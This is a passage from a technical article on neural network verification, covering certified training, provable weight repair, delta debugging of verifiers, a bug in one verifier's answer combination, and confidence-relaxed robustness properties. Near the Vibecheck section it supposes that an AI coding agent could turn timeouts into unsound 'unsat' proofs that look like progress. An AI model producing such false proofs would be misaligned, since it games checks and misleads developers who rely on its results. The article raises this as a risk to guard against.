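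The new network, though, replaces the clipped value with a straight line, which is wrong by up to $\tfrac13$ for each input. The stability term doesn't measure this error, so the rest of the loss has to keep the network accurate.

In the paper's experiments, training for sparser weights (with more zeros) had already made some intractable queries solvable, and the stability term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. This is some evidence that unstable neurons cause slow verification, because the researchers reduced their number and the running time fell. But retraining also changes the weights, the margins and the function, so it isolates the cause less cleanly than adding unstable neurons with ReluSplitter does.

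Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. Let $-c$ be the output weight of the second ReLU in each pair, currently $-1$. The interval bound on a pair is $-c$, so a loss based on interval bounds pushes $c$ down, and once $c$ is below $\tfrac14$, interval bounds prove the property. Training on adversarial examples would not push $c$ down, because the true minimum occurs where both ReLUs output 0, and changing $c$ has no effect there. The proof again has a drawback, since with $c = 0.2$ a pair outputs 1.8 at $s_i = 1$ instead of 1.

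MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), mixes the two kinds of training:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, training uses only interval bounds. A smaller $\alpha$ usually improves accuracy on ordinary images but makes the network harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the six networks in the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark were trained with this method.

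The table compares two of them with the networks from the ReLU stability paper, on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Radius | ReLU stability: accuracy | ReLU stability: proved robust | MTL-IBP: accuracy | MTL-IBP: proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 40.45% | 20.27% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The newer networks are larger, and a stronger verifier checked them, so the improvement isn't due to the training method alone. Their accuracy is still far below that of ordinary classifiers, which get well over 90% of these images right. Certified training also doesn't guarantee that the verifier finishes, as the timeouts on this benchmark showed.

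Both kinds of training use only bounds that a program computes from the weights. Neither requires anyone to know what a neuron does.

### Editing weights to remove a violation

If the property is false for the network, making proofs easier doesn't help, and the network's behaviour has to change. Provable repair looks for a small change to the weights that is guaranteed to remove the violation.

Take the constructed network with $P = 1$, and suppose training had given the second ReLU an output weight of $-3$ instead of $-1$:

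$$y = \tfrac14 + \max(0, s + 1) - 3\max(0, s).$$

The property $y > 0$ now fails for every $s$ from 0.625 up. Suppose a verifier returns the counterexample $s = 0.7$, where $y = -0.15$. At this fixed input the ReLUs output 1.7 and 0.7, so $y$ is a linear function of the output weights. If the second weight is $-w$, requiring $y \ge 0.01$ means

$$\tfrac14 + 1.7 - 0.7w \ge 0.01,$$

so $w$ can be at most about 2.77. A linear program can find the smallest such change even with thousands of weights and many inputs to correct.

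This repair fixes the input $s = 0.7$, but at $s = 1$ the output is still about $-0.52$. Changing output weights doesn't move the points where the hidden ReLUs switch, so the function stays linear between neighbouring points among $-2$, $-1$, 0 and 1. Requiring $y \ge 0.01$ at those four points therefore covers the whole range. The constraint at $s = 1$ then gives $w \le 2.24$, and the repaired network provably has the property everywhere in the range.

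*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends this idea to earlier layers. An edit there can move the inputs of later ReLUs across zero, so the output is no longer linear in the edited weights. The method therefore keeps two copies of the network. The original copy determines which side of zero each ReLU is on, and the edited copy computes the values. With the sides fixed, the output is linear in the weights of any one edited layer, but the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by adding constraints that make the network linear over each region under repair.

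Covering a region through its corners or linear pieces becomes impossible when there are many inputs. With $P = 100$, the constructed network has $3^{100}$ pieces, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, use a relaxation instead. They write the bounds on the output in terms of the new weights and use a linear program to choose weights for which the bounds satisfy the property. They report finding edits for violated competition properties within 45 seconds. Because the guarantee comes from a relaxation, the edit makes the property both true and easy to prove.

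A verifier that times out returns no counterexample, so repair methods that need one can't be used. Methods that edit the network using a relaxation could still be used, but if the property was already true, they would change a correct network to make it easier to verify, as certified training does.

### Choosing which weights to edit

Several edits can remove the same violation. The table shows four for the example above, each of which changes one number. The first three are the smallest changes that guarantee $y \ge 0.01$, and the last restores the original network.

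| What changes | From | To | Output at $s = 0$ | Output at $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU's output weight | 1 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Second ReLU's output weight | $-3$ | $-2.24$ | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Second ReLU's output weight | $-3$ | $-1$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A program that minimises the change would edit the first ReLU's weight, even though it was already correct, because that ReLU outputs 2 at $s = 1$ and a small change to its weight therefore has a large effect. All four networks satisfy the property, but only someone who knows that the pair is supposed to clip $s + 1$ at 1 has a reason to choose $-1$. Understanding the mechanism isn't needed to satisfy the property here, but it helps to restore correct behaviour that the property doesn't specify. More examples of correct behaviour could supply the same information. If only the second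 weight can change, requiring $y = 1.25$ at both $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ forces it to $-1$.

Fault localisation is the attempt to identify the neurons responsible for unwanted behaviour before editing them. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) intervene on a neuron by setting it to different values, measure how much the behaviour changes, and use an optimiser to adjust the neurons with the largest effect. In the example, intervention would find the right neuron, because setting the second ReLU's output to 0 removes the violation and setting the first's to 0 makes it worse. The method doesn't prove that its repair works, so a verifier still has to check the result.

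To show that localisation helps, researchers need to apply the same editing method to other neurons or layers and compare the results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) did this for language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the model's activations in one place at a time, to find where the model seems to store a fact. They then edited the fact at different layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work.

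Each of these edits changed a single fact, and the researchers judged them by the model's answers to prompts rather than by proofs, so the result doesn't rule out using circuits to guide provable repair. But it does show that knowing where a network does something doesn't necessarily tell you the best place to change it.

### Shrinking a query until the bug is visible

If a verifier gives a wrong answer, its developers have to find the mistake in its code. This is hard when the query involves a network with thousands of neurons, because the verifier runs a lot of code unrelated to the error. Delta debugging, a standard technique in software testing, automatically shrinks an input while checking that it still triggers the bug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) applies this technique to verifiers.

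DelBugV takes a query, a faulty verifier and a second verifier that serves as a reference. If two verifiers disagree, running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which one is faulty. DelBugV then repeats three steps:

1. Make the network smaller.
2. Run the verifiers on the smaller query.
3. Keep the change if the faulty verifier returns an invalid counterexample, or if both verifiers give definite answers that disagree. Otherwise undo it and try another.

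The tool doesn't need the reference verifier if the faulty one keeps returning invalid counterexamples, since running the network exposes them. When the tool does use a reference, there is a small risk that during shrinking the reference becomes wrong and the faulty verifier right. Elsaleh and Katz suggest using several reference verifiers that must agree.

DelBugV shrinks the network in two main ways, both based on the counterexample from one of the verifiers. It can fix every ReLU in a layer as active or inactive, whichever it is at that input. This makes the layer linear, and DelBugV merges it with the next one. It can also combine two neurons in the same layer by averaging their incoming weights or, if only one of them is active at that input, delete the one that outputs 0. Before either step, it converts convolutional layers to fully connected ones.

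The paper's example network has one input $x$, two hidden layers of three ReLUs and one output. At $x = 5$, the ReLUs in the second hidden layer receive 4, 2 and $-2$. DelBugV passes the first two values through unchanged, replaces the third with 0, and merges the layer into the output:

$$y = 0.2\,r_1 + 0.75\,r_2 - 0.5\,r_3 + 6,$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the outputs of the first hidden layer. At $x = 5$ these are 0, 0 and 2, so both networks output 5. At $x = 0$, the original outputs 11 and the smaller one 4.5. That is acceptable here, because the smaller network only has to trigger the same bug. As an interpretation of the original it would be unfaithful.

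Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving four verifiers. Eleven came from ACAS Xu networks, which have 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. DelBugV reduced these to between 6 and 13 neurons, and it reduced an image classifier from 9,326 neurons to 12. The average reduction across the tests was 96.8%.

In six of the 13 cases, only an input layer and an output layer remained. These queries have no activation functions, so a wrong answer can't come from relaxing or splitting ReLUs. The fault is more likely in how the verifier reads the query, handles rounding or checks the output constraints. A developer can learn this without knowing what the original network did.

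In a test that only merged neurons, choosing pairs in a better order saved DelBugV attempts but didn't produce a smaller network. Choosing pairs arbitrarily led to a successful merge 37.2% of the time, and starting with inactive neurons that had similar values raised this to 75.9%. Both methods ended with networks 96.0% smaller. Elsaleh and Katz measured only the size of the queries, not whether developers fixed the bugs faster.

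DelBugV rejects a change if a verifier times out on the result, so it doesn't diagnose timeouts. One could adapt it to keep changes after which the run still times out, but each test would then take the full time limit. With a ten-minute limit, a hundred tests would take almost 17 hours.

The query also couldn't shrink as far, because it may need many neurons to time out. At the speed assumed earlier for β-CROWN, branch and bound with the better splits would solve the constructed network within ten minutes if it had no more than about 165 inputs, so removing pairs from the 400-input version would stop at about that size. The result would be a smaller network of identical pairs, which might still help a developer notice that each pair needs its own split.

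### A mistake in combining answers

DelBugV leaves the property unchanged, because properties are usually simple already. But some bugs are in how the verifier handles the property. Troxell and colleagues found one in a popular open-source verifier, which they don't name.

To prove that a classifier is robust, a verifier has to rule out every other class. A counterexample is any input that the network assigns to class 2, or to class 3, and so on, so the query joins these conditions with "or". The verifier checked the conditions one at a time with a mixed-integer solver before starting its main search, and returned only the result of the last check.

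Suppose class 1 is correct and the solver finds that class 2 can win but classes 3 and 4 can't. The right answer is sat, but the verifier would have returned unsat, the result for class 4, and so reported a false property as proven. It would have returned sat if the classes had been renumbered so that class 2 came last. The error occurred only when this preliminary check was switched on and the last condition couldn't be met but an earlier one could.

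The repair combines the results explicitly. The verifier now returns "sat" as soon as it finds one condition that can be met, and "unsat" only after it has ruled out all of them. If it has found none that can be met but some remain unresolved, it returns "unknown". The verifier's developers reviewed and accepted the fix.

Troxell and colleagues found the bug by asking the verifier about a distance slightly larger than the exact radius of their networks, where the correct answer had to be sat. This required a reliable answer from another method, but not an explanation of how the network reaches its decisions. Testing only robust networks would have missed the bug, because unsat would have been correct every time.

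### Changing settings and building new verifiers

Changing the verifier's settings is enough to fix some timeouts. These settings may include the relaxation, the splitting rule, the number of cases to bound at once and the options of the solver it calls. In the competition, the teams supply the settings. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark. The NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning, and Agate's developer changed only the number of cases processed together on benchmarks with large networks.

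A program can also search for good verifier settings by testing them on sample queries. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022) did this for the mixed-integer solver inside two verifiers, in *Speeding Up Neural Network Robustness Verification via Algorithm Configuration and an Optimised Mixed Integer Linear Programming Solver Portfolio*. They ran several configurations in parallel, each suited to different queries, which reduced running times and timeouts. The search uses only past running times, so the chosen settings may do worse on queries unlike the samples.

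A verifier's settings can only select among methods it already contains. On the constructed network, turning on joint relaxations could help, but if the verifier doesn't implement them, someone has to write the code.

Vibecheck shows how quickly this can now happen. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning created mainly by telling an AI system what they wanted. It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition, scoring 574 of 600 points in the extended track.

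Almost all of Vibecheck's methods already existed. In the competition report, Vibecheck's developers list bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (another way to represent sets of possible values), mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN. They describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". None of these methods requires interpreting the network.

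The two developers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that answered fewer than half as many competition queries correctly. Because nnenum entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor, the difference can't be attributed to coding methods alone. But the queries were the same, so at least 1,730 that nnenum did not answer correctly needed only a different verifier or different hardware.

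The competition returns result files to the teams, so a developer or a coding agent can look at the failed queries and change the code. This makes repairs faster but also encourages tuning to the benchmarks, which the organisers want to reduce. It also risks introducing wrong answers, because a change that turns a timeout into an unsat answer looks like progress whether or not the proof is valid. Vibecheck received no penalties, but the competition doesn't catch every false proof. Queries with known answers are therefore especially useful for checking code that an AI agent wrote.

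### Discarding low-confidence counterexamples

Sometimes the network and the verifier both work as intended, but the property is the problem. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) concludes that many of the counterexamples that leading verifiers report are false positives, which violate the stated property without revealing a real fault. It proposes properties that account for the network's confidence.

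A classifier's confidence in a class is usually the softmax of its scores, evaluated for that class. Under Afzal's relaxed robustness, a counterexample doesn't count if the network's confidence in the wrong class is below a threshold. In one example, a network correctly classifies a picture of a horse with high confidence. Changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 can make the network misclassify the picture, but always with low confidence. It therefore fails ordinary local robustness but passes the relaxed version with a threshold of 80%.

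With two classes, a confidence of at least 80% in the wrong class means that it leads by at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Relaxed robustness therefore requires the margin to stay above $-1.39$ instead of above 0. In the constructed network, interval bounds already give $y \ge -\tfrac34$, so the query that caused timeouts is now trivial for any $P$.

With more classes, the confidence depends on all the scores. If the network gives a class at least 80% confidence, that class must lead every other by at least 1.39. But a lead of 1.39 doesn't guarantee 80% confidence. With ten classes, that takes a lead of 3.58 over each of the others. A verifier that looks only for leads of 1.39 can therefore prove relaxed robustness, but it has to compute the confidence of any counterexample it finds. Afzal develops an approximation of softmax to do this. He also converts properties into extra layers at the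 end of the network, so that existing verifiers can check them without modification.

His thesis also describes other variants:

- Strong robustness adds a requirement that the confidence in the correct class must not fall too far. Some images of ships, horses and deer fail this test even though their predicted class never changes.
- Top-$k$ robustness accepts a change to any class that was among the network's $k$ highest for the original image.
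- Affinity robustness accepts only the confusions that a user has listed in advance.

Top-2 robustness and affinity robustness can give different results for the same image. In one example, a network correctly classifies a handwritten 4 with 23.56% confidence, and a small change turns the answer into 9. The image passes top-2 robustness because the network already ranked 9 second. It fails affinity robustness if the list of tolerated mistakes allows a 4 to become only an 8. A person has to decide which mistakes are tolerable, because neither the network's mechanism nor its confidence can determine that.

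### When a weaker property hides a fault

A weaker property always makes some failures disappear, so a successful proof doesn't show that the change was justified. Suppose the constant in the constructed network were $-0.4$ instead of $\tfrac14$. The network would still be right at the central point, where $y = 0.1$, but wrong whenever the average of the brackets is below 0.4. Its confidence in the wrong class would never exceed 60%, so it would pass relaxed robustness at 80%. If the system acts on the highest-scoring class whatever the confidence, a mistake at 60% has the same consequences as one at 99%.

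The weaker property is appropriate if the deployed system handles low-confidence outputs differently, for example by asking a person to decide. The system's confidence threshold must then be at least as high as the one in the proof. If the proof excludes only mistakes above 80% confidence but the system acts at 70%, it could still act on mistakes made with confidence between 70% and 80%.

A developer can also easily change a network's confidence without changing any of its decisions. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves every predicted class the same. But in a two-class network, it lowers the confidence of a mistake with a margin of $-5$ from 99.3% to 62%, so relaxed robustness at 80% no longer counts that mistake. This could remove most counterexamples even though the classifier would still make the same mistakes. A confidence threshold is meaningful only if someone has checked that the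 network's confidence matches how often it is right, including on altered inputs.

That isn't guaranteed. The thesis reproduces a well-known example in which a network correctly classifies an image of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small to see, it classifies the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An 80% threshold would keep this counterexample, but picking the answer with the higher confidence would give the wrong one.
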